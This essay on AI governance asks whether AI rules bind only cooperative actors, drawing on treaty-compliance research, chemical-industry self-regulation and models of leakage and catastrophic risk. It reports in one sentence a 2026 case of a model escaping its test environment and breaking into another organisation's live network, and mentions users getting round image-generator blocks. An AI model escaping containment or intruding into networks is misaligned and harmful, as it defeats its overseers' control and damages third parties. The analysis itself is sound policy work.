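# AI rules that bind only the actors who were already cooperative

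## What does it mean for an AI rule to bind only the willing?

Rules for artificial intelligence (AI) range from companies' public promises to statutes with heavy fines. Critics object that many of these rules bind only the willing, meaning that the companies that follow them would have behaved much the same anyway, while the people who cause the harm ignore them.

Three kinds of measure draw the objection most often. Commitments are promises about future conduct. In September 2026, for example, executives of six AI companies signed an accord at the White House on internal controls and outside audits (NPR, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). Disclosures describe how a developer built and tested a model. One example is the documentation form in the EU's code of practice, which *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (European Commission,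 2025) presents as a voluntary way to show compliance with binding duties. Labels mark content as artificial. EU law has required them even on the output of older systems since 2 December 2026, according to *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Sexual deepfakes show why the objection is strong. *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* (Köver, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google already block requests to depict a person naked, although users can get round the blocks. "Nudifier" sites, whose whole business is removing the clothes from people in uploaded photos, only require users to tick a box. A pledge against sexual deepfakes would require little change from the two large companies, so they could easily sign it, but the nudifier sites would have no reason to. Auditors would then spend their time on the firms that least needed an audit, and the public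 would hear that the industry had acted while the nudifier sites carried on as before.

Those who write the rules may have no better incentives. Just Security's *The Tragedy of AI Governance* argues that the actors with the most leverage over AI have the least interest in regulating it. It adds that when the largest companies do call for regulation, it is partly because they hope friendly rules will secure their position and raise their competitors' costs. If that is right, a long list of signatories may indicate that a rule demands very little.

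Some companies whose products are used to cause harm do sign AI rules, although the complaint assumes that careful companies sign and harmful ones stay away. Köver writes that the largest wave of public attention to sexual deepfakes came from Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, whose users made countless such images in early 2026, some of them of children. Grok's developer, xAI, has signed one chapter of the EU code, and its founder, Elon Musk, signed the White House accord. A *signatory*, an actor that has formally accepted a commitment, code or treaty, is therefore not always a *cooperative actor*, one that accepts a rule and would have met much of it anyway. An *outsider* is an actor that does not accept the rule, cannot be reached by it, or breaks it unseen, so a signatory that secretly breaks its word is also an outsider.

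### Three ways to miss an actor

An actor can decline a voluntary rule. Microsoft and Amazon attended the White House event in September 2026 but did not sign the accord (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Both companies appear on the European Commission's list of signatories to the EU code, so refusing one agreement is poor evidence that a company is careless in general. Declining also does not always free a company from the underlying duty. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, so it must show by other means that it meets the EU's requirements on transparency and copyright.

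An actor can also be beyond the reach of the authorities that enforce a rule. Clearview AI, a US company, says it has gathered more than 60 billion photos from the internet, and it sells police forces and other state bodies a tool that identifies people from their faces. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers any company that processes the data of EU residents, wherever it is based. The French, Greek, Italian and Dutch authorities have fined Clearview roughly €100 million under this regulation. According to the privacy group noyb, Clearview neither challenged those decisions nor obeyed them. Solomon (2025), an investigative news outlet, explains that the company appears to have no offices, assets or legal representatives in the EU, and that European authorities have no power to seize its property in the United States.

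A rule's reach can depend on how it is enforced, though. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview AI in Austria, where prosecutors can pursue managers personally, which could matter to managers who might one day want to travel to Europe. The Star's *Clearview AI faces criminal complaint in Austria for suspected privacy violations* (2025) described the case as a test of whether criminal enforcement can succeed where administrative penalties have struggled.

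Finally, an actor within an enforcer's reach can still break a rule without being detected. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, collected the AI policies of 5,114 academic journals. About 70% had one, and nearly all of those policies required authors to declare their use of AI. He and Bu also searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that declared AI help with the writing. Many of the other authors probably had nothing to declare, so a better measure is the ratio of papers with statistical signs of AI text to papers that disclosed it, which was about 40 to 1 in the first quarter of 2025.

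Some authors may not disclose AI use because journals are often vague about how much help an author must declare. But breaking the rule also carries little risk, because the method can only estimate the share of AI text across a large group of papers. An editor has no reliable way to tell whether a single manuscript contains it.

### Binding laws can miss too

An AI rule binds only the willing when, in practice, the only actors who follow it are those who were already cooperative. This is different from being voluntary, which means that actors may refuse the rule. A statute with large fines can bind only the willing as easily as a pledge can. A legislature can take away the option to refuse, but passing a law does not by itself make the law enforceable against a foreign company or make a hidden breach visible.

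The EU's ban on nudifiers is a recent case. Since 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act has prohibited systems that create realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In *The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (2026), Mantzarlis and Benjamin Shultz found that nine of the 10 most-visited nudifier sites were still accessible in Germany and Italy on the first morning. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. Shultz told WIRED that the ban was "functioning as a recommendation, rather than a prohibition" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect*, 2026).

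The finding covers only one morning, too soon for any authority to have investigated and fined anyone, so it shows only that the prospect of a fine had not persuaded these sites' operators to comply in advance. There is still reason to expect slow progress, because national authorities enforce the ban, and a week before it began 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia still lacked a proper framework for doing so, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026).

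Breaches are also hard to prove. Mantzarlis and Shultz did not want to undress a real person, so they uploaded a photorealistic AI-generated image to 10 sites. None rejected it on content grounds, eight began to undress it without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. But the ban protects identifiable people and the woman in the image did not exist, so the test is strong evidence of weak safeguards but does not prove that a site broke the law. Mantzarlis concludes that regulators will need either to see fully how the sites process images or to have a legally protected way to test them with real photos donated for the purpose.

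Anyone can download and run the parameters of an open-weight model. Someone who alters such a model on a home computer is hard to find, and regulators can observe little of what that person does.

### Compliance is not effect

*Compliance* is how closely conduct matches a rule, whatever the reason. The *effect* of a rule is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. It is easy to measure compliance and report it as effect. Wang, Huang and colleagues, in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, scored companies' public behaviour against eight commitments from 2023, and OpenAI scored highest, at 83%. That score measures compliance, since OpenAI might have earned most of those points without the commitments.

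Crediting the rule with all 83% would overlook a *selection effect*, in which actors accept a rule because they already behave as it requires. The risk of this mistake is greatest when a rule has little *depth*, meaning it requires little change from what actors would have done anyway. The 2026 accord may be such a rule, because the companies were already taking some of its steps or had already promised to, as NPR noted.

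A rule can change how the companies under it behave but have a smaller overall effect if the activity moves to actors outside the rule. This movement is called *leakage*. If a mainstream image generator tightens its filters and its users switch to a nudifier site, the generator complies better, but the number of deepfakes may not fall.

In the journal study, whether the policies appear to have failed depends on which effect is measured. He and Bu found that AI-assisted writing grew at the same pace in journals with and without an AI policy, and concluded that the policies had failed to restrain it. But 96.8% of the journals that required disclosure allowed AI for writing and editing. Most policies were not meant to restrain AI-assisted writing, so equal growth is weak evidence against them. The missing disclosures are the more serious failure. He and Bu also didn't know when journals had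 introduced their policies, and some may have been too new to affect the papers in the sample.

### Why "criminals ignore laws" does not settle the matter

The objection to rules that bind only the willing is much older than AI. In the American gun debate, the slogan is "if you outlaw guns, only outlaws will have guns." Current Affairs' *What Gun Advocates Don't Understand About Economics* (2017) separates two claims in it, that a ban disarms the law-abiding and that it does not stop the outlaws. Both have counterparts in AI, where a rule may burden careful developers without restraining careless ones.

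A commentary at IVN, a US political news site, answers the claim about outlaws by arguing that nearly every law forbids something some people want to do. If expected disobedience were a reason not to legislate, few laws would be left. This is correct, but it shows only that the objection is too broad, not that any particular rule works.

In The Daily Economy's *Arguments Against The Death Penalty and Gun Control*, the economist Art Carden grants that the average criminal will not obey a law but points out that the marginal criminal still might. The marginal actor is the one for whom the gains and losses from breaking the rule are nearly equal, so a small change in either can change the decision.

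Let *g* be what an actor gains by ignoring a rule, and let *k* be the expected penalty that the rule adds for ignoring it. Then *k* = *p* × *F*, where *p* is the chance of detection and *F* is the penalty that would actually follow, whether a fine, lost business or a damaged reputation. Actors with *g* below zero would comply anyway, and actors with *g* above *k* ignore the rule. The rule changes the behaviour only of actors whose *g* lies between zero and *k*.

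Suppose there are 100 providers of image tools. Sixty would block sexual deepfakes without any rule, 25 would stop offering them only if a rule raised the expected cost enough, and 15 would carry on regardless. The rule's effect is the 25 providers it adds, which raise compliance from 60 to 85. A journalist who investigates only the 15 can accurately report that they ignore the law, but won't learn whether it changed the 25. If the middle group were empty, compliance would stay at 60 and the rule would have no effect, even if an annual report presented the 60 as a success. And if the 15 make nearly all the images, changing the other 25 matters less than their number suggests.

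In the same formula, all three ways of missing an actor push *k* towards zero. A company that declines a pledge faces almost no penalty for ignoring it. Regulators know what Clearview does, so *p* is high, but they cannot collect, so *F* is small. For someone who writes a journal article, *p* is close to zero.

Actors vary in how willing they are to comply, and the same actor can be more willing in one case than in another. Clearview disregarded the fines from EU authorities but appealed against the British one. By paying lawyers to contest that fine, it is at least treating it as a cost. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, gives 19 to 21 October 2026 as the dates of a hearing on how far UK law extends to firms abroad.

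Evidence that a rule has changed anyone's behaviour is harder to find. The share of papers disclosing AI use rose from 0.01% in early 2023 to 0.43% two years later, and He and Bu suggest that policies may be guiding some researchers towards openness. That is possible, but two-thirds of the disclosing papers appeared in journals with a policy, and about 70% of all journals in the study had one. These proportions are close to what one would expect if the policies made no difference, though the comparison is rough because journals differ in size.

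### Norms, liability and infrastructure

If a rule's reach depends on *k*, extending the rule to an actor that never agreed to anything requires raising *k* for that actor. Three main things could do this.

Norms work through reputation and the expectations of peers. In academic publishing, they may currently discourage authors from disclosing AI use, because authors fear it will cast doubt on their work. If editors and reviewers came to treat disclosure as routine and concealment as misconduct, the same concern for reputation would give authors a reason to follow the disclosure rule.

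Liability depends on what an actor does, whether or not the actor has signed anything. Köver explains that under the new EU provisions, a person who removes the safeguards from an open model is responsible for the result as if it were a new system. Voluntary practices can also become the basis for later law. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, gives the example of aviation, where safety practices that airlines first adopted by choice became the foundation of federal regulation.

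Infrastructure offers a way to act against people whom no court can find. A *gatekeeper* is an intermediary, such as a browser, cloud provider or app store, that can refuse service to those who ignore a standard. Mantzarlis found that the nudifier sites rely on mainstream companies, including Google and the web-services provider Cloudflare. On the day the ban began, the European Commission asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta to explain how nudifiers reach users through their services and what they had done to limit it. Governments can also act on the infrastructure directly. The US Justice Department, for example, has seized the domains of sites that published deepfake nudes (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). None of these measures affects a model that already runs on someone's own computer, because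 it needs no app store, search engine or domain name.

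## If the signatories comply, did the rule change anything?

Lawyers and political scientists have argued over this question for decades, mostly about treaties. A state can refuse to sign a treaty, just as a company can refuse a voluntary AI code, and no world police force makes it comply if it does sign. Most states still seem to comply with most of their treaties.

*On Compliance* (Chayes and Chayes, 1993) gives an influential explanation of why states tend to follow treaties. International law binds a state only with its consent, so governments negotiate treaties that suit their interests. Following a treaty is also less work than weighing its pros and cons each time, and an official who proposes an outright violation will find it hard to persuade others. When states fall short, the cause is more often vague wording or a lack of means than a deliberate decision to cheat. The paper therefore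 recommends that the parties treat a breach as a problem to solve together, rather than rely on sanctions, which are costly, hard to organise and of doubtful use.

Their working assumption was that states generally comply, but they did not claim to have measured how often, and they doubted that anyone could. They asked how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. They also knew that a treaty can fail even when its members fully comply. The members of the whaling convention kept to its quotas, but the whale population crashed because the quotas were too high.

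### States choose treaties they can keep

In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) accepted that compliance was generally good but denied that this made enforcement unimportant. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras rehearse 75% less than before, and 15 in a rival district that made no cuts. She counts the mistakes, finds few in either district and concludes that rehearsals make no difference. But an orchestra that is short of practice can play Haydn instead of Mahler, so she can learn little about the cuts from her count unless she allows for the difficulty of the music.

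Governments rarely spend years negotiating an agreement that they expect to break, so a high rate of compliance may mean only that they chose easy ones. Downs and colleagues proposed estimating a treaty's depth, or how much it demands of the states that sign it, from the situation at signing or from the trend in the years before.

A model of two countries' tariffs shows why depth matters. Without a treaty, each country sets its tariff at 100%. Both gain if both make a cut, but each does better still, for a while, by cheating as the other keeps its word. The victim can then punish the cheat by abandoning the treaty for *n* periods. Cheating does not pay as long as

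gain from cheating for one period ≤ (δ + δ² + … + δⁿ) × benefit of the treaty per period,

where δ is what a benefit of 1 in the next period is worth today. With δ at 0.95, the value in the model, two periods of punishment deter any gain up to 0.95 + 0.95², or about 1.85 times the treaty's benefit per period. Even a permanent punishment deters only gains up to 0.95/0.05, or 19 times the benefit, because distant losses count for little.

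Deeper cuts bring larger benefits, but the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits do. In the model, sustaining a 5% tariff cut takes two periods of punishment, and no length of punishment can sustain a cut above about 37%. The exact figures depend on the preferences the model assumes, but the general point is that a shallow agreement can survive with hardly any enforcement. For such an agreement, *g* in the earlier formula is so close to zero that a tiny *k* is enough.

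Downs and colleagues then looked for deep treaties without enforcement and found few. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to freeze their land-based missile launchers at existing levels, but the United States was not building any at the time. Most of the cuts in ozone-depleting chemicals credited to the Montreal Protocol came before states ratified it. The exceptions included the large arms reductions at the end of the Cold War, but Downs and colleagues replied that the collapse of the Soviet system had changed what these states would have done without a treaty. They may be right, but nobody can observe what a state would have done without a treaty, so a sceptic can always call a deep treaty shallow after the fact.

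Their best evidence for enforcement comes from an international regime to reduce oil pollution from tankers. From 1954 to 1978 the regime limited how much oil tankers could discharge at sea, and tankers discharged at least three times the legal limit. It then began to require separate tanks for ballast water, and ports could detain or turn away a ship without the right certificate. One day in detention cost an operator about $20,000, far more than a typical fine. Compliance became almost perfect, even though the new tanks were expensive and reduced cargo space.

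### A gap of 75 points and an effect of 17

Selection can distort how effective a company code appears. Suppose six of ten firms sign a code. Five of those six already did what it requires before it existed, and so did one of the other four. Afterwards, all six signatories comply, and still only one of the others does.

| | Before the code | After the code | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six signatories | 5 of 6 (83%) | 6 of 6 (100%) | 17 points |
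| Four others | 1 of 4 (25%) | 1 of 4 (25%) | 0 points |
| Gap between the groups | 58 points | 75 points | 17 points |

Signatories' compliance rate is 75 points higher than that of other firms, but 58 points of that gap existed before anyone signed. Someone who looks only at the results could wrongly credit the code with the whole gap. The remaining 17 points come from a single firm, and the number of compliant firms across the industry rose from six to seven.

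Even the 17 points depend on the assumption that the sixth firm would otherwise have carried on as before. If it had already ordered new equipment for its own reasons, the code had no effect.

### Did a monetary treaty change its signatories?

The same problem appears with real states in the International Monetary Fund (IMF) treaty. A state that accepts Article VIII promises not to restrict payments for current international transactions, such as a company's purchase of foreign currency to pay for imports. *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?* (von Stein, 2005) examined up to 133 IMF members from 1967 to 1997. Signatories had restrictions in 26% of the yearly observations and non-signatories in 76%, a raw gap of 50 percentage points.

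Much of the change came before states signed. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions began to fall sharply, from 70% to 31%. In those years, they behaved much like states that had already signed, once the analysis allowed for economic conditions. This fits the IMF's practice of pressing members to remove their restrictions first and encouraging them to sign afterwards.

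Von Stein compares the problem to a drug trial in which patients choose whether to take the drug. Sick people take it and healthy people do not, so comparing the two groups' health is a poor way to measure the drug's effect. A researcher can correct for differences that appear in the data, such as economic growth or the use of IMF credit. But a government's commitment to open markets is harder to measure, and it may lead a state both to sign and to avoid restrictions.

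She used three equations to estimate how likely a state is to sign, how likely a signatory is to restrict payments, and how likely a non-signatory is to do so. Each includes a term for influences that the data do not capture. She found that the unmeasured influences that made states more likely to sign also made signatories less likely to restrict payments. After correcting for this, she predicted the behaviour of the average non-signatory with the non-signatories' equation and then with the signatories', and took the difference as the treaty's effect.

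The treaty made a state 13 percentage points less likely to reimpose restrictions in the first year after lifting them. By the second year the effect had almost vanished, although a model without the correction put it at 23 points. Von Stein concluded that Article VIII mainly screens states. Qualifying to sign takes enough effort to deter governments that do not intend to comply, so investors can learn something useful from a signature even if it does little to restrain the government.

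Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, replied that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. A government signs because it intends to comply. When circumstances later make it tempting to impose restrictions, the government tries harder to avoid them because it has staked its reputation on complying. Evidence that a treaty screens governments is therefore not evidence against its constraining them.

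They also argued that a treaty can cause reforms before signing, if governments make them in order to sign. In the example of the ten firms, suppose that two of the five early compliers changed their conduct during the negotiations so that they could join. Compliance among the signatories would then have risen from three firms before the talks to all six, an increase of 50 percentage points instead of 17. Von Stein had anticipated this argument and doubted that it fitted Article VIII. States behaved worse in the years after signing than in the year they signed, which is odd if they were building a reputation, and future signatories already differed from other states long before they signed.

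The statistical criticism is more damaging. Von Stein's signing equation included a variable that marks the years after a state has signed, which perfectly predicts that the state is a signatory. Simmons and Hopkins showed that the method cannot give reliable estimates with such a variable. They also ran her model without the correction for hidden influences, and the first-year effect rose from 9.8 points to 13.7. Selection therefore explained only a small part of the difference from earlier, larger estimates, and most of the difference came from other choices, especially how the model handled time.

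Simmons and Hopkins instead matched each new signatory with a non-signatory that had a similar record of restrictions and similar economic conditions. They added measures of political will, such as whether the state had opened its economy to foreign capital. In the year after signing, signatories were 24.2 points less likely to have restrictions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 3.9 to 43.1 points, so the effect could be small or very large. They found matches for only 42 to 47 of the 66 signatories, and the matched states they describe still had restrictions about 66% of the time shortly before signing. The result therefore provides little evidence about states that had reformed well before signing.

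Both sides found some effect soon after a state lifts its restrictions. They still disagree about how long the effect lasts and whether the earlier reforms should count as effects of the treaty. Matching cannot settle this, because two governments can match on every recorded measure and still differ in how much they want reform.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1989, five years after a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, the US chemical industry's trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices but no limits on emissions. A company could meet the requirement to keep reducing waste by using less office paper. Companies assessed their own progress, and in the programme's first decade the association expelled no member for falling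 short.

King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), followed 3,606 chemical facilities from 1987 to 1996. They compared each facility's reported emissions, weighted by toxicity, with those of similar-sized facilities in the same part of the industry. Firms with higher emissions than their peers were more likely to be members. Selection can therefore run in the opposite direction from the treaty case, with a code attracting the firms that most need its help or reputation. Some of the difference may not be real, though, because members might have reported their emissions more carefully.

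The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period, but members improved more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with its own record over time, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so their study is better evidence that the programme did not help than that it did harm. They also found that members improved no faster after 1990 than before, while non-members sped up. Non-members may have sped up because the programme drew critics' attention to them. If so, it did some good that a comparison of members with non-members would miss.

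Lenox credited the industry's overall progress mainly to public pressure and more efficient production, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). The trade association responded that it had since replaced the codes with a modern management system and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification.

Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* deals with selection more directly. It uses conditions at a company's other plants as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects whether the company joins but does not directly change pollution at the plant under study. If local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure does not directly reduce pollution at a Dow plant in Louisiana. The method fails if plants share what they learn about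 reducing pollution, because the New Jersey clean-up would then affect pollution in Louisiana whether or not Dow joined.

In the version published in 2013, which covers 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. An earlier draft found no change on average, and increases of 7 to 9% in some analyses of air pollution. The size of the harm is therefore uncertain, but neither version found an average reduction.

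The programme probably did prevent some accidents, but the estimated number depends heavily on the method. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, estimated that membership prevented 2.99 accidents a year per 100 plants, a fall of 69%, though this estimate is significant only at the 10% level, a weak standard. In the raw figures, member plants had more accidents than others, 1.59 a year per 100 plants compared with 1.12, as the same economists reported in *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*. Their correction reverses the sign because it implies that more dangerous plants tended to join. When they used matching instead, the estimated benefit shrank to 0.66 accidents.

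Finger and Gamper-Rabindran attribute the contrast to what each goal requires of companies. Preventing accidents mostly requires managers' attention, and it lowers a company's insurance and liability costs. Cutting pollution often requires expensive new equipment and may bring the company no profit. If this is right, Responsible Care changed behaviour where companies were already close to wanting the change, and failed where the rule would have had to push them far beyond what they would have done anyway.

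Many critics blamed the lack of outside checks, and from 2005 the association required members to have independent auditors certify their management systems. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) studied 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 and found no discernible effect of certification on emissions. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2018) found no significant effect on accidents either. Both studies measure what certification added to the existing programme, so they do not contradict the earlier finding that membership reduced accidents. They do suggest that auditing does not make up for shallow commitments, since an auditor can confirm that a company has a system for setting environmental goals even if the goals are modest.

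The programme may have served its members in another way, by protecting the industry's reputation. This was one of its purposes, and it could do this without reducing pollution. Barnett and King found in *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors* that after the programme began, an accident at one chemical firm did less harm to the others.

### Designs that separate selection from effect

The surest way to remove selection bias is to assign a rule at random, as drug trials assign treatments. No one can force randomly chosen companies to sign a voluntary code, but a standards body could choose at random which signatories receive an outside audit first. Comparing the early and late groups would then measure the effect of the audit, but not of the code.

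When actors choose whether to sign, researchers can compare how much signatories and outsiders change over the same period, as in the ten-firm table. This design, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the two groups would have changed in parallel without the rule. The assumption matters in practice. An early study credited 33/50, a voluntary programme of the US Environmental Protection Agency, with large cuts in pollution. Innes and Sam (2008) note in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions* that later researchers argued the effect disappears once the analysis accounts for changes over time. For an AI code, the records should begin before the negotiations, or reforms that companies made to sign will be mistaken for existing practice.

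Matching and instrumental variables help when signatories and non-signatories were different from the start. Matching works only if the data include whatever led companies to sign. An instrument can deal with hidden motives, but only if it affects conduct solely through the decision to sign, an assumption researchers can rarely prove.

All these comparisons except the random audit need enough companies that haven't signed, and the AI industry may have too few. There are only a handful of frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out that in other concentrated industries nearly every firm adopts a self-regulation programme at the same time, which makes its effect hard to identify.

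Partial signatures offer one way around this. xAI, for example, signed only the safety chapter of the EU code. If signing matters, xAI should have improved more on safety than on transparency and copyright, and by a wider margin than companies that signed the whole code. But one company is thin evidence, and xAI may have picked the chapter it found easiest to follow.

How signatories act when a promise becomes hard to keep is also useful evidence. Suppose a rival is about to release a new model, and a developer can match the date only by skipping a safety test it has promised to run. If signatories delay and similar companies outside the code do not, the code becomes a more plausible explanation for the delay. A careful company might have delayed anyway, so the best evidence would be an internal release plan from before it signed, showing whether it already planned to run the test.

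## How much does it matter that the worst actors stay outside?

A rule that changes how its signatories behave can still prevent little harm if outsiders cause most of it. It can also prevent a good deal of harm even if the worst offenders ignore it. How much it prevents depends largely on how the conduct of separate actors combines to produce the total harm.

### Sums, weakest links and best shots

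Economists have studied this problem for public goods, which are benefits, such as clean air, that reach everyone no matter who pays for them. They traditionally assumed that the total supply is the sum of what each person contributes. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives. If *x*ᵢ is what person *i* contributes and *X* is the amount that everyone gets, the three possibilities are:

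- summed: *X* = *x*₁ + *x*₂ + … + *x*ₙ
- weakest-link: *X* = the smallest *x*ᵢ
- best-shot: *X* = the largest *x*ᵢ

A sea wall is a weakest-link good because water comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest is. A cure for a disease is closer to a best-shot good because everyone benefits if one laboratory succeeds.

When protection depends on the weakest link, people who want that protection have a reason to do their share. A landowner who neglects one stretch of the flood wall gets flooded along with the neighbours. With a best-shot good, where only the largest contribution counts, everyone is tempted to leave the work to someone else. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found that people free-rode least in the weakest-link case and most in the best-shot case. But the operator of a nudifier site has no such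 reason to cooperate, because the operator makes money from the harm that the rules are meant to prevent.

The economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems in much the same way. *Why Cooperate?* (Anomaly, 2009), a review of Barrett's book of the same name, gives the main examples. A single country could deflect an asteroid for everyone. Eradicating polio requires every country to take part. Protecting the ozone layer and slowing climate change take the combined effort of many countries, but a few small ones, such as Monaco, can stay out because they emit too little to matter.

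AI harms are spread across these categories. Deepfake abuse is mostly a summed harm. Each image hurts the person it shows, so a thousand fewer images is an improvement even if a million remain. For someone targeted by a determined abuser, though, protection is a weakest-link good, because the abuser needs only one tool that works.

Most accidents at frontier developers also add separately to the total harm, so preventing one helps whatever other developers do. In July 2026, according to the consultancy report *The Offensive Frontier* (Booz Allen, 2026), a model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. A developer that prevents such an accident protects the organisation it would have hit. But an accident big enough to be a catastrophe for everyone only has to happen once, so one developer's precautions don't protect people if another developer causes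 it.

Releasing a dangerous open-weight model comes closest to a pure weakest-link problem. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, an analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute, explains that once a model is released, its developer can neither withdraw it nor stop users from removing its safeguards. One release is enough to make that level of capability available to everyone, even if every other developer holds back.

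### When harms add up

Suppose that signatories account for 80% of some activity, such as image generation, and 40% of the harm it causes. Outsiders account for the rest, so they cause six times as much harm per unit of activity. A rule that halves the signatories' harm would cut total harm by a fifth, even if no outsider changed. Achieving the same reduction through outsiders alone would require cutting their harm by a third.

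Leakage can undo this gain. Let *m* be the number of units of activity that move from signatories to outsiders, and let *r* be the harm that each of those units causes after the move. The signatories' own rate is now 0.25, so the total harm is

0.25 × (80 − *m*) + 60 + *r* × *m* = 80 + (*r* − 0.25) × *m*.

The gain disappears when total harm returns to 100, at *m* = 20 / (*r* − 0.25). If the activity that moves takes on the outsiders' rate of 3, *m* is about 7.3 units, or 9% of the signatories' original activity. If more than that moves, the rule increases total harm.

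The result is very sensitive to how the movers behave:

| Harm per unit after moving | Harm saved if 5% of signatories' activity moves | Share that must move to cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|
| 3 (the outsiders' rate) | 9 units | 9% |
| 1 | 17 units | 33% |
| 0.5 (the signatories' old rate) | 19 units | 100% |
| 0.25 (the signatories' new rate) | 20 units | the gain remains |

Many users who switch to an outsider's tools would probably stay careful. A film studio might switch because a signatory's image filter keeps blocking its horror scenes, but it would not start making sexual deepfakes.

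However, the users with the strongest reason to move are those the rule stops from doing harm. Suppose the rule saves its 20 units only by driving away the users who caused them, and they cause the same amount of harm elsewhere. Total harm is still 100, although the signatories can truthfully report that harm on their own services has halved. A regulator would therefore need to track harm across the whole market, including traffic to nudifier sites as well as the requests that mainstream tools refuse. Tax authorities face a similar problem when deposits move from havens that share information to havens that do not.

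One way to limit leakage is to penalize staying outside. Once enough countries had joined the Montreal Protocol, it imposed trade sanctions on those that refused to comply. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change applied only to 38 wealthy countries, which gave more than 150 others an incentive to leave the work to them. Barrett attributes much of the difference in the treaties' success to these incentives. Anomaly finds this plausible but incomplete, because cheap substitutes existed for the ozone-depleting chemicals, while clean energy was expensive. In the earlier formula, countries outside the Montreal Protocol faced a higher *k*, but they also had a smaller *g* to give up.

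### When one failure is enough

A different calculation applies to a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose that three signatories each have a 2% chance of causing it and one outsider has a 5% chance. If these risks are independent, the world escapes only if all four avoid it, so the total risk is

1 − 0.98³ × 0.95 ≈ 10.6%.

A rule that halves each signatory's risk to 1% brings the total down to

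1 − 0.99³ × 0.95 ≈ 7.8%.

The rule removes about a quarter of the total risk, even though the most dangerous actor hasn't changed. Halving the outsider's risk instead would leave a total of 8.2%, so in this example halving the risk from all three signatories helps slightly more. But even if the signatories became perfectly safe, the outsider's 5% risk would remain.

The benefit shrinks as the outsider becomes more dangerous. If *q* is the outsider's risk, halving the signatories' risks lowers the total risk by about (1 − *q*) × 2.9 percentage points, which is 2.8 points when *q* is 5% and 1.5 when *q* is 50%. In the pure weakest-link case, where the outsider is certain to cause the catastrophe, the signatories' caution does not reduce the total risk.

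These percentages are only illustrative, and the conclusion depends on two assumptions. The first is that developers' failures are independent. Developers that use similar methods may miss the same problems, and if the outsider would fail in every case in which a signatory would, the total risk is 5% with or without the rule. The second is that the outsider does not react to the rule. If it rushes to overtake rivals that have slowed down, its own risk may rise, and an increase from 5% to just under 8% would cancel the whole gain. Because of this kind of competition, some companies' safety promises include clauses that release them when rivals are careless.

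### How long a head start lasts

If an outsider is sure to release a dangerous capability eventually, restraint by the leading developers can only delay the harm, by roughly as long as the outsider takes to catch up.

The best open-weight models are currently months behind the best closed models in general ability. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open-weight model's score on a broad index. On 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 93 days behind. The gap had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grew because no better open model came out. The 64 days matter more for a rule on the leaders, because that is how long this level of ability was publicly available only in closed models.

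The leading open-weight model is Chinese, so a rule that bound every American developer would leave the open-weight lag at two to three months. If the Chinese developers also held back and Amazon did not, the lag would be closer to six months, because the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Open-weight models are further behind on hacking, where the danger from open release has received the most attention. AISI estimated in July 2026 that they trailed closed models by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the gap at six to seven months, based on GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai. The newest estimate, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), compares Kimi with a closed Anthropic model from June. The two performed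 about equally well in three simulated networks, which implies a gap of about five months. AISI concludes that the gap has stayed about the same, while the hacking ability available to anyone has increased.

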